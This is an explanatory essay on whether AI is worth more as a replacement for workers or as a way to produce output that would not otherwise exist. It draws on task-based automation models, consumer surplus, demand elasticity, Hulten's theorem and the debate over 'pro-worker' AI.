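# AI as capability expansion versus drop-in replacement for workers: which is worth more

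## Background: tasks, wages and how the value of a technology is measured

The two broad ways artificial intelligence can add to an economy are doing existing work for less money and producing something that people would otherwise have gone without. When an AI system answers calls to a company's support centre, callers get roughly the same answers as before and the company saves on wages. Economists call this drop-in replacement, or labour substitution. When an AI system gives medical advice in a district that has no doctor, it saves no wages because nobody was doing the work. Its value lies entirely in the advice, and this kind of use can be called "capability expansion".

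Economists disagree about which use is worth more. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because they measure different things and call them all "value".

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A support agent looks up accounts, works out what went wrong, issues refunds and calms angry callers, and the employer can use a person or a machine for each of these. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models this choice as a comparison of unit costs, in which a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine's cost per unit of output falls below a worker's. If an agent costs $30 an hour and settles six billing queries an hour, each query costs $5, so the firm would switch to software that settles one for $2. Replacing the agent at this task is called automation. If the agent keeps the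 task and settles twelve queries an hour with the software's help, it is called augmentation.

When machines improve gradually, a firm switches when the two unit costs are equal, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in US private-sector total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. This estimate is less certain than the precise figure suggests, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". AI may also depart from the gradual pattern, because a new model can already be far cheaper than the worker when it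 is released, so the employer saves money immediately.

Automation rarely eliminates a whole occupation. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. The effect on wages depends on the tasks that remain. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans. Jones expects wages to fall for Uber drivers, because a machine can do all the tasks in their job.

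### Surplus and the four measures of value

People usually pay less for a thing than it is worth to them. As Bessen recounts, the French engineer Jules Dupuit saw in 1844 that when stone gets cheaper, existing buyers gain and other people start buying it for uses that were too expensive at the old price, such as paving roads. A good's surplus is what it is worth to its users minus what it costs to produce.

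Suppose four people each want an hour of advice on a tax dispute, and the hour is worth $200, $120, $60 and $20 to them respectively. An adviser charges $100, which is also what the hour costs to provide. Two people buy, and the surplus is $100 + $20 = $120. If an AI system then gives equally good advice at a cost and price of $10, all four buy, and the surplus rises to $190 + $110 + $50 + $10 = $360. Of the extra $240, $180 is money saved on the two consultations that would have happened anyway, and $60 comes from the two people who used to go without.

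So replacement is the larger part of the gain here. But if the town had never had an adviser, there would be no cost to save, and the whole $360 would be new. (One caution about counting in dollars: the fourth person may put only $20 on the advice because $20 is all that person can spare. Surplus measured this way gives little weight to poor people's needs.)

The same town shows why four common measures of a technology's value come apart:

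- The adviser's firm, if it buys the AI, saves $180 on its two existing consultations. It keeps that money only until competition forces the price down.
- The vendor of the AI takes in $40, at $10 for each of the four consultations.
- GDP, the market value of what a country produces in a year, starts from spending, and spending on tax advice falls from $200 to $40. Statisticians correct for falling prices, so real GDP can still rise, and it rises again if the adviser finds other productive work. Free advice leaves no sale to record.
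- The users are $240 better off.

Economists have tried to measure the gap between what vendors earn from AI chatbots and what the chatbots are worth to users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked some 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. The main vendors' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 was about $14.2 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate over time, put the surplus at $183 billion by July 2026. As a precedent for the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only around 3% of the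 social returns from major advances in the later twentieth century.

The average is high because a minority of keen users receive most of the surplus. Half of the users would have given up their chatbots for about $11.50 a month. If everyone valued them at that rate, the total would be near $16 billion, not far from what the vendors earn. The surplus could be larger than the estimate, because the calculation caps values at $500 and 12% of respondents turned down even that amount. It could also be smaller, because nobody actually had to give anything up. The survey also does not separate work that users would have done anyway, only more slowly, from help they would never have had.

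GDP also leaves out some of the investment firms make early in a technology's life. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, August 2026), the economist Chad Syverson compares employees who put up an office building with employees who redesign a company around AI. Accountants count the building as output but the redesign only as an expense, even though it too will benefit the company for years. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms reorganise and too high later, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. With earlier technologies, the low phase could last more than a decade. US output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. But the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, and Syverson does not think anyone can yet say how much of it is due to AI.

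### Whether cheaper output means fewer workers

If software doubles the number of calls each support agent can handle, the company can halve its staff or take twice as many calls. The outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

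In Bessen's model of a competitive market, the price equals the wage divided by output per worker, p = w/A, and employment equals the quantity people buy divided by output per worker, L = D(p)/A. A 1% rise in output per worker therefore changes employment by (ε − 1)%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, so jobs grow if ε is above one and shrink if it is below one. If productivity doubles and the price halves, the industry needs 50% more workers if purchases triple, but 40% fewer if purchases rise by a fifth.

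Both things have happened, in the same industries. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and the mills kept hiring. By the late twentieth century people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further productivity gains cost jobs. Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, show the same slide in steel and cars:

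| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation goes back to Dupuit. When a good is expensive, many people have uses for it that they cannot afford, so a price cut brings in new demand. Once most needs are met, a further cut adds little demand. Medical advice in a district without a doctor looks more like cotton in 1810, when many needs were still unmet. A support centre probably looks more like cotton in 1995, since few customers want to ring more often just because the calls cost the company less.

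The model has limits that matter for AI. It assumes people still do part of the work. If a machine does all of it, higher demand creates no jobs in that occupation, however much buyers benefit. Bessen, writing in 2019, also meant the analysis to hold for only ten or twenty years.

### Bottlenecks and the labour share

Making one task cheaper or faster also helps less when another task limits output. Suppose an insurer must write up each claim and then send someone to inspect the damage. The writers can finish 10 claims a day and the inspectors can visit 12 sites, so the firm settles 10 claims a day. If AI lets the writers finish 1,000, the firm settles only 12, because the inspectors are now the bottleneck. A hundredfold improvement in writing has raised output by a fifth, and further improvement in writing won't raise it any more. The insurer gains more by retraining a few writers as inspectors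 than by buying better software. The benefit of medical advice can be limited in the same way, if the patient needs a drug that no pharmacy in the district stocks.

Jones calls such steps weak links. In the model he built with Tonetti, output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if every other task is available in infinite quantity. His favourite example is that infinite software would make the US only about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of its GDP. The history of computing also suggests this, since people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near that much more productive.

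How tight the limit is depends on how easily an economy can substitute one task for another. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That result is sensitive to its assumptions. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half, the Jones and Tonetti production function reproduces the 2% figure for software, but it also implies that infinite output from half of the economy, by share of income, would double GDP.

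Bottlenecks also affect who gets paid, because scarce steps earn high returns. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Jones's simulations start with 38.2% of income going to the owners of capital, which leaves about 62% for labour. People who expect the largest gains to come from replacing workers start from this share, but it doesn't measure those gains. When the support centre replaces agents with software and charges the same price, wages become profit and payments to the vendor. The economy as a whole gains only if the former agents produce something else or have better uses for their time.

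By contrast, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show in their model that creating tasks in which people have the advantage always raises the labour share and the demand for labour. They attribute the slow growth of US employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement of workers by machines, especially in manufacturing, slower creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

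### Hulten's theorem

To get from single tasks to the whole economy, economists usually start with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement, it gives

productivity gain ≈ s × c

where s is the affected tasks' share of total costs and c is the proportional cost saving on them. If tasks that absorb 5% of all costs become 30% cheaper, the economy can make everything it made before with 1.5% fewer resources, and can put the freed resources to other uses. The rule works for losses too. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by a fiftieth. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the formula to AI on the condition that AI works by cutting costs or raising productivity in particular tasks.

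The formula is a first-order approximation that takes today's cost shares as given, but a large change alters those shares. When demand is elastic, spending on the cheaper good grows, so each further saving counts for more. Spending on a cheaper task shrinks if other tasks are the bottleneck, and further savings then count for less. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended the theorem to cover these effects, which depend on how easily firms can substitute one input for another and on how industries supply each other.

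New goods are harder to account for. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the formula to project a decade of gains from AI, but explicitly assumes a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti also fix the set of tasks. They tried a version with new varieties of goods but dropped it as too complicated.

In the tax advice example, two consultations at $100 each became 90% cheaper, so Hulten's formula gives a gain of $180. The true gain was $240, and the formula falls short because it leaves out the two people who had been going without advice. In the town that never had an adviser, spending on advice starts at zero, so the formula gives a gain of zero, but the true gain is $360.

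## How to tell replacing a worker from expanding what can be done

### The drop-in remote worker

An AI that substitutes for an employee is usually called a "drop-in remote worker". The phrase comes from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. At the time, chatbots could do about as much thinking on a problem as a person does in a few minutes. Aschenbrenner expected developers to teach them to plan, correct their own mistakes and use a computer as a person does, including joining video calls and reading shared documents. A company could then onboard such an agent like a new hire and leave it to work alone on a large project for weeks.

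Companies have to redesign their workflows around weaker models, and Aschenbrenner suspected that this would take longer than building better models. A "drop-in" agent that can take an employee's place needs much less redesign, so companies could quickly put it to work on any job that people do remotely. The economic value of AI might then jump instead of rising smoothly.

"Drop-in" only describes how easily a company can put an AI agent to work. The company can give the agent the job of someone it has just laid off, which is drop-in replacement, or a job it could never afford to fill, which is capability expansion.

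### Two questions and four cases

Two questions tell these uses apart. Does a person still do the task? And would the output have existed, or reached the person who needed it, without AI? Either answer to one can go with either answer to the other, which gives four cases:

| | The output would have existed anyway | The output would not have existed |
|---|---|---|
| **A person still does the task** | An engineer writes the usual maintenance report in half the time | A patent examiner makes comparisons with older inventions that used to take too long |
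| **AI does the task alone** | Software settles billing queries that support agents used to settle | Software translates a shop listing that nobody would have paid to translate |

The left column contains savings and the right column contains capability expansion. Drop-in replacement is the bottom left case.

Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, built a tool that drafts reports on the state of factory machinery, which its engineers then correct. The tool reportedly halved the time engineers spend on each report (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*). This is augmentation, because the engineers keep the task. But if the factory gets the same report as before, the gain is a cost saving, as it is when software replaces a support agent.

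The translated listings are real too. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, cite a finding that machine translation on eBay raised sellers' exports by 17.5%. Few sellers would have hired a translator for a single listing, so the software probably took little work from anyone. It let foreign buyers read listings that they couldn't read before. No person does any translating here, and yet people can buy and sell things that they otherwise would not have. A fully autonomous AI can therefore expand what is possible. (The seller still does the selling, so the first question only has a clear answer once it is about a particular task.)

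Augmenting workers often expands what can be done, but either can happen without the other. People who write about AI often treat them as the same thing. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) contrasts AI that mimics people with AI that augments them, and credits augmentation with creating new capabilities. But the engineers who wrote reports faster were augmented without gaining a new capability, and the eBay translations were a new capability that didn't augment anyone's translation work. Acemoglu and his co-authors give another example like the translations. Measuring blood glucose used to take expertise, which put it out of reach for many people with diabetes, until automation made it cheap and easy.

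Some of the confusion comes from two meanings of "augmentation." The journalist John Markoff uses the word for machines that do things people can't, and Agrawal and colleagues adopt that meaning. Software that suggests replies to a support agent is automation by Markoff's definition, because the best agents already knew what to reply. It is augmentation by the more common definition, because the agent still talks to the customer.

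The second question is harder to answer than the first, since nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Some of the extra eBay exports may have replaced sales that other sellers would have made. A student who gets a proof explained by a chatbot might otherwise have asked a teacher later, in which case the AI only made the explanation faster and cheaper. One tool can also replace a worker and make new work possible on the same day, as the AI system in the tax advice example did. So it makes more sense to classify each piece of output than to classify the tool.

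### Five categories of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues classify technologies by their effect on workers, and call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if someone needs it and few people have it. American crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, though both keep traffic from colliding. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, whereas controllers need years of training.

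Most of their examples come from electrical work:

| Category | What it does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at their present tasks | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
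| Automating | Moves tasks from workers to machines | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down |
| New task-creating | Creates work that calls for new expertise | Fibre-optic networks, lighting that senses occupancy | Up | Up |

The first two categories are ambiguous because prices can fall. A better cable stripper lets each electrician install more cable, but if the price of installation falls faster than output rises, electricians earn less.

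Automation can hurt workers by reducing demand for their labour and by making what they know worthless. Whether it makes their knowledge worthless depends on which task is automated. Word processors and AI both automate part of a screenwriter's work. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatens to do the storytelling that studios pay them for.

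Acemoglu and colleagues say that only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. When builders started putting fibre-optic networks into offices, they needed people who knew how to plan and maintain them, and no existing group of workers lost that work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, such new tasks also raise the labour share. By an estimate they cite, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But a new task has to require scarce expertise to pay well. Most of the more than 1.5 million jobs Amazon created between 2000 and 2024 were in warehousing and delivery, which people can learn quickly, so the pay was low.

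Some critics think the goal behind the definition is wrong. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, rejects the premise that policy should steer innovation away from displacing workers.

Some of the most useful applications of AI hardly fit these categories, which makes the scheme difficult to use for judging total value. An AI system that gives medical advice in a district without a doctor takes no task from any local worker, makes no worker more productive and may not create any new work for people. Automation is probably the closest category, since doctors do this work elsewhere, but it is also the only one that Acemoglu and colleagues classify as plainly not pro-worker. They say that technologies outside their definition of "pro-worker" can still be desirable. But a reader who took "pro-worker" to mean "valuable" would rank this system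 near the bottom, even though all of its output is new.

### Trying the definitions on real and imagined tools

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their categories with three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. About 161,000 people did this job in the US in 2024, at a median salary of $79,000. Mechanics must be certified or work under someone who is.

The first tool, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses a helmet camera to guide an untrained person through a repair, down to which screw to turn. Someone still does the physical work, so the airline may not cut any jobs and might even hire more people. But it would have no reason to keep paying mechanics' wages for work that now takes only basic skill with tools. By the two questions, this is replacement, because the tool diagnoses the fault and the airline gets the same repairs for less. It would hurt current mechanics, but as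 Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, it would also open the job to people who now do lower-paid work.

The second tool, the AMT Assistant, helps trained mechanics diagnose faults, advises them on regulations and fills in their paperwork. When it does the paperwork, it saves time on work they would have done anyway. When it helps a novice with a repair that the airline would otherwise have given to a veteran, it levels expertise, but the airline still gets the same repair. It expands what the airline can do only when it helps someone fix a rare fault that nobody could have fixed before. Veterans might welcome help with rare faults but resent competition from novices.

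The third, AMT Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues call it unequivocally pro-worker because they assume that almost nobody does this work yet, so the trainees compete with no one. That verdict depends on timing because, as they point out, an even better version released a few years later would bring in competitors for the people the first version trained. How much of the new work the tool creates is also debatable, since rocket companies need mechanics with or without it and could train them more slowly by other means. AMT Liftoff expands what can be done only where a shortage of trained mechanics would otherwise have prevented the maintenance or delayed it too long.

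The pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and reads the oxygen level in the blood. Before it existed, one worker drew blood, a second analysed it and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. A medical technician can now do the whole job in seconds. Acemoglu and colleagues classify the device as expertise-levelling and say that it created no new task, because staff were already measuring blood oxygen. They are right about the task, but staff can now measure blood oxygen much more often. The device saves money when it replaces a blood test that a doctor would have ordered, but when it tracks a patient's oxygen continuously through an operation, it gives the surgical team readings that no series of blood samples could have provided in time.

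Levelling also raises the most awkward problem for the "pro-worker" definition, which seems to ask for technology that spreads expertise and also keeps it valuable. The economist Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, objects in *wtf is pro worker ai* that spreading expertise makes it less scarce, and scarcity is part of what makes it valuable. He compares levelling with teaching. People who could read once earned a premium, and universal schooling took it away, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that they call levelling ambiguous, not harmful. Gans's comparison is still a good reason not to treat a fall in experts' wages as a loss to society, because part of that fall is money their customers save.

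### When automating one worker's skill helps another

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the distinction between automation and augmentation is misleading, because the same technology can automate one person's work and augment another's. They call the favourable version of this a "Turing Transformation", in which AI automates a rare skill and opens a job to many people who lacked it.

Their model adapts one by Acemoglu. A job consists of two tasks that must be done in equal amounts. Only skilled workers can do the first well, but anyone can do the second. Suppose there are 100 skilled workers and 200 others, each with two hours to work and able to earn $25 an hour elsewhere. A skilled worker who spends an hour on each task makes one unit, which sells for $100. The firms hire only skilled workers, who make 100 units and each earn between $50 and $100, depending on how well they bargain.

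Now an AI system does the first task for $50 a unit, so all 300 workers can spend both hours on the second task. Splitting the job between person and machine wastes 30% of the output, so each worker completes 1.4 units instead of two. The firms make 420 units worth $42,000 and spend $21,000 on AI, which leaves up to $21,000 for wages, or $70 per worker. At that wage, unskilled workers go from $50 to $70, and skilled workers who used to earn $100 lose $30. Workers as a group still come out ahead, because even if every skilled worker had earned $100, the 300 workers together would have made $20,000 before.

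The result depends on many people waiting to enter the occupation. With only the 100 skilled workers, as Acemoglu's original model assumes, the firms would make 140 units. After paying for the AI, they would have at most $7,000 left for wages, less than the $10,000 that skilled workers could earn before. Firms might then not adopt the AI, but they could still use the threat of adopting it to bargain wages down.

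Something like this happened with ride-hailing. London's taxi drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets since 1865, and most studied for it for three or four years. Phones now give the same directions for free, and apps such as Uber let almost anyone with a car carry passengers. In the US, Acemoglu and colleagues count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. Over the same period, their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average across the economy. Agrawal and colleagues regard ride-hailing as a Turing Transformation because it gave work to far more people than it hurt. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call it pro-worker because it turned the drivers' expertise into a commodity. The two groups largely agree about what happened but disagree about how much weight to give the drivers who were already there.

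Augmentation can also make things worse for many workers. By Markoff's definition, personal computers and the internet are augmenting technologies, because they do things that people can't. Agrawal and colleagues cite evidence that both mostly benefited educated, well-paid workers, and that computers displaced bookkeepers and clerical workers.

One weakness of the model is that it leaves out buyers. Output more than quadruples in the example, from 100 units to 420, yet every unit still sells for $100. If the price fell to about $86 while the AI still cost $50 a unit, the unskilled workers would again earn only the $50 they could earn elsewhere. So whether the transformation helps anyone besides customers depends on how much more customers want to buy.

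### What buyers decide

This is the basis of a broader objection. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that AI's effect on workers depends on the economy rather than on the AI. Fertiliser automates none of a farmer's tasks, but it raises yields, and people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms end up needing fewer workers, as the cotton mills eventually did. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, but teller employment held up because the machines increased demand for bank branches. The iPhone did reduce teller employment, by making mobile banking possible and branches less necessary.

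The iPhone example is weaker than the one about fertiliser. Tadepalli says the phone fits the definition of a pro-worker technology, but a banking app takes over transactions that tellers used to handle, which looks a lot like automation. The general point doesn't depend on this example, however, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of that point. They describe pro-worker AI as a vision for using technology, not as a distinct technology. They also compare an AI assistant that coaches cleaners with disabilities to the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers, and guess that the two differ little in their technology.

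Both sides discuss More Like This, a search tool at the US patent office. Examiners have to check whether an invention is new, which could take a full day of sifting through thousands of documents. The tool finds similar documents in seconds. Acemoglu and colleagues call it tentatively pro-worker, provided examiners use the time saved to do better or deeper work. Tadepalli thinks that condition is too weak a basis for policy, because no one can tell from the tool whether the office will meet it.

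In an invented example, an office has 100 examiners who each work 1,600 hours a year. Each application takes 20 hours, so the office handles 8,000 a year. An hour of work costs $75, and the office charges applicants exactly what the work costs, $1,500 per application. Then a search tool that costs almost nothing cuts the time to 12 hours and the fee to $900.

- If applications stay at 8,000, the office needs 60 examiners. Applicants save $600 each, or $4.8 million in total.
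- If the lower fee brings in another 8,000 inventors who couldn't justify paying $1,500, the office needs 120 examiners. The original applicants still save $4.8 million. If a review is worth $1,200 on average to the new applicants, they gain $300 each, or $2.4 million.
- If applications stay at 8,000 but the office spends the eight spare hours on comparisons that used to be impossible, it keeps all 100 examiners and the old fee. Nobody saves anything. The gain is whatever the better decisions are worth, and the office has made a good choice only if that is more than $4.8 million.

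The same tool can cut examiners' employment by 40%, raise it by 20% or leave it unchanged, depending on the number of applications. Employment stays the same at about 13,300 applications. Tadepalli is right that we can't say in advance whether the tool will be good or bad for examiners.

Changes in employment are also a poor guide to where the value comes from. When applications double, two-thirds of the gain is money saved on applications the office would have handled anyway, even though hiring 20 more people makes the change look like expansion. When the office does deeper searches, employment stays the same, but the whole gain comes from work that would not otherwise be done.

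The objection therefore weakens the "pro-worker" label more than the division between saved costs and new output. It also affects that division, because the amount of new output depends partly on buyers, and a tool that only saves money in one market may open up a large unmet demand in another. But once we know who bought what, and who would otherwise have gone without, we can split the total gain into the two parts whatever happened to employment. In the patent office, the split depends only on how many inventors were staying away because of the fee, which the tool's designers can't know.

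## The argument that new output is worth more than saved wages

Brynjolfsson makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Turing Trap*. Much of the essay is about power, because workers whom machines can replace lose their ability to bargain. But it also contains a separate claim about value, that "automating labor ultimately unlocks less value than augmenting it to create something new". The reasoning is roughly this:

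1. When machines take over work that people already do, existing goods get cheaper.
2. People can only get so much value from those goods, even if the goods are free and unlimited.
3. People and machines together can do far more than people can do alone, because machines can perceive and handle things that people can't.
4. Most of the value that economies have created since ancient times came from new goods and services, not from cheaper versions of old ones.
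5. So helping people make new things is worth more than replacing them.

### A society with all its work automated

To show that old goods have limited value, Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that could do all the work the Greeks did then. The machines herd sheep, make pots, weave tunics, mend carts and bleed the sick. Nobody has to work and bloodletting is free, but without later inventions such as antibiotics, everyone is still far poorer and sicker than people are today.

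The obvious objection is that the Greeks would have taken up other work over the next 3,500 years. When machines took over farm work and weaving in real economies, people moved into other jobs, many of them new. Some Greeks would have studied disease or experimented with metals, and with the whole population free to do so, modern medicine might have arrived many centuries earlier. Automation would then deserve some of the credit.

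Brynjolfsson could accept all of this and still say that the medicine was worth more than the free pots. So the thought experiment shows that a society can gain only so much by making a fixed list of goods more cheaply, but not that replacing workers is a bad way to get new goods, because the replaced workers may be the people who invent them.

The conclusion also goes beyond the premises because it favours augmenting workers, while the premises only support producing new goods. The machine translations on eBay were new output, but they didn't augment any translator. In Brynjolfsson's other example, costs might have fallen a little if Jeff Bezos had put robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops. Amazon instead offered a far larger selection, customer reviews and the chance to order from home at any hour. This is a good example of new output being worth more than saved wages, but it doesn't show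 the value of augmenting workers, since Amazon's website also operates without cashiers.

Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of the past two centuries, citing a more than tenfold rise in wages since 1820. A British building labourer earned 16 times the cost of subsistence in 1820 and 167 times in 2000. Augmentation can raise wages because employers pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. But automation can also raise wages, by taking over some tasks and leaving people more productive at the rest. Jones and Tonetti credit automation with most of the growth in American productivity since 1950, so rising wages don't establish which use of technology was worth more.

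### How much sales have to grow

An example with invented numbers shows when new output is worth more than the saving. In each of two markets, a technology cuts the cost and price of a service from $100 to $50. Demand in each market is linear, so every dollar off the price adds the same number of sales.

| | Widely used service | Rarely used service |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at $100 | 100 | 20 |
| Sales at $50 | 200 | 120 |
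| Saving on existing sales | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Gain on new sales | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Total gain | $7,500 | $3,500 |

When the price falls from $100 to $50, existing buyers save $50 on each purchase. New buyers gain less, because they didn't think the service was worth $100. Their gains range from nearly $50, for someone who would have paid almost $100, to almost nothing, for someone who would have paid barely more than $50. If demand is linear, new buyers gain $25 on average, half the price cut.

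If Q₀ is sales before the cut, Q₁ is sales afterwards and Δp is the size of the cut, then

saving = Q₀ × Δp

gain on new sales = ½ × (Q₁ − Q₀) × Δp

The gain on new sales is larger than the savings when ½ × (Q₁ − Q₀) is greater than Q₀, which means output has to more than triple (Q₁ > 3Q₀). In the patent office example, applications only doubled, so two-thirds of the gain was still savings.

Sales can triple much more easily for a service that hardly anyone receives than for one that most people already use. Suppose 2% of people with a certain legal problem get advice, and a cheaper AI service raises that to 20%. Sales grow tenfold, and the new advice is worth four and a half times the saving on the old. If nobody got advice before, the whole gain is new, as in the town that never had an adviser. Economists treat a good that hasn't been invented the same way, as one whose price is so high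 that nobody buys it, like antibiotics for the Greeks in Brynjolfsson's example.

The threshold is different if demand has a constant price elasticity instead. Halving the price then has to more than quadruple sales for the new output to be worth more than the savings, which requires an elasticity above two. Bessen's rough estimate for cotton in 1810 was 2.13, so new cloth would have been worth slightly more than the saving on old cloth. The elasticities for early steel and cars were well above two. With the late-twentieth-century elasticities for the same three industries, halving the price would have raised sales by 12% at most, and nearly all the gain would have been savings on existing output.

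But the rule only describes how a gain divides between savings and new output. The widely used service in the table produces more than twice the total gain of the rarely used one, although most of that gain is savings. A service can also be rarely used because few people want it. Showing that AI's new output will be worth more than its savings across a whole economy would require evidence that unmet demand is large and that a lower price (or a working product) is enough to meet it.

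### What happened when factories got electric motors

People who think businesses should do more than replace workers with machines often cite the history of factory electrification. The economist Paul David made it famous as a parallel to computers, which, like electric power, were slow to raise productivity. David wrote *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) to show economists puzzled by the delay that a similar one had happened before.

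In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Inventors had working electric lights by 1879, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor, because burning coal to turn the shaft directly wasted less energy than using it to make electricity first. Many factories then moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines.

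The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and one department could stop for changes without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that the extra output from each unit of capital and labour mattered more than the energy saved.

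David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for some three decades. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80% in the same decade.

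David and Wright don't think lack of imagination explains the whole delay. Many owners had steam-era plants that still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. Labour also became more expensive when mass immigration from Europe ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. David and Wright attribute the surge to electric power combined with this change in the labour market.

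The economics writer Noah Smith applies the story to AI in *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* (2024). He argues that AI companies resemble the owners who only replaced the engine. They talk constantly about replacing employees because a machine doing an existing job is much easier to picture than work nobody has done yet, or the business that would sell it. Many attempts at replacement had disappointing results in 2024. McDonald's had abandoned an AI drive-through after too many mistakes, and the Goldman Sachs analyst Jim Covello reported that AI could update financial models faster than people but at six times the cost.

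Those examples are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. Smith also reported the opposing view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in an interview with Smith that one-for-one replacement would start to work as models improved. A better electric motor would still have turned the same shaft, whereas a better AI model can take over work that an earlier one got wrong.

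The electrification of factories is strong evidence that a new technology pays off more when people redesign production around it. It is weaker evidence that new output is worth more than savings, because much of the gain in the redesigned factories came from using less labour and capital per unit. New output came where lower prices attracted new buyers, as they did for cars, and where electricity made new products possible. The comparison with replacing workers is also loose, because the first factory owners to adopt electricity used it to replace steam engines.

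### Acemoglu's estimate of the savings

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated what AI would add to American productivity over ten years, using Hulten's formula. The estimate multiplies a few numbers:

- AI could affect tasks that make up about 20% of the economy.
- Using AI would be profitable for about 23% of those tasks, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%.
- In experiments, AI made workers roughly 30% more productive. Labour is about half of costs, so the total cost of a task falls by about 14 or 15%.
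- Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or a little over 0.06% a year.

The second number, 23%, cuts the result by more than three-quarters. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a paralegal paid $40 an hour who uses AI for a 20-minute drafting job. If the AI saves five minutes but the paralegal has to set it up and check for errors, it may not be worth using. But the 23% came from a study of computer vision, and there is little reason to expect language models to have the same costs.

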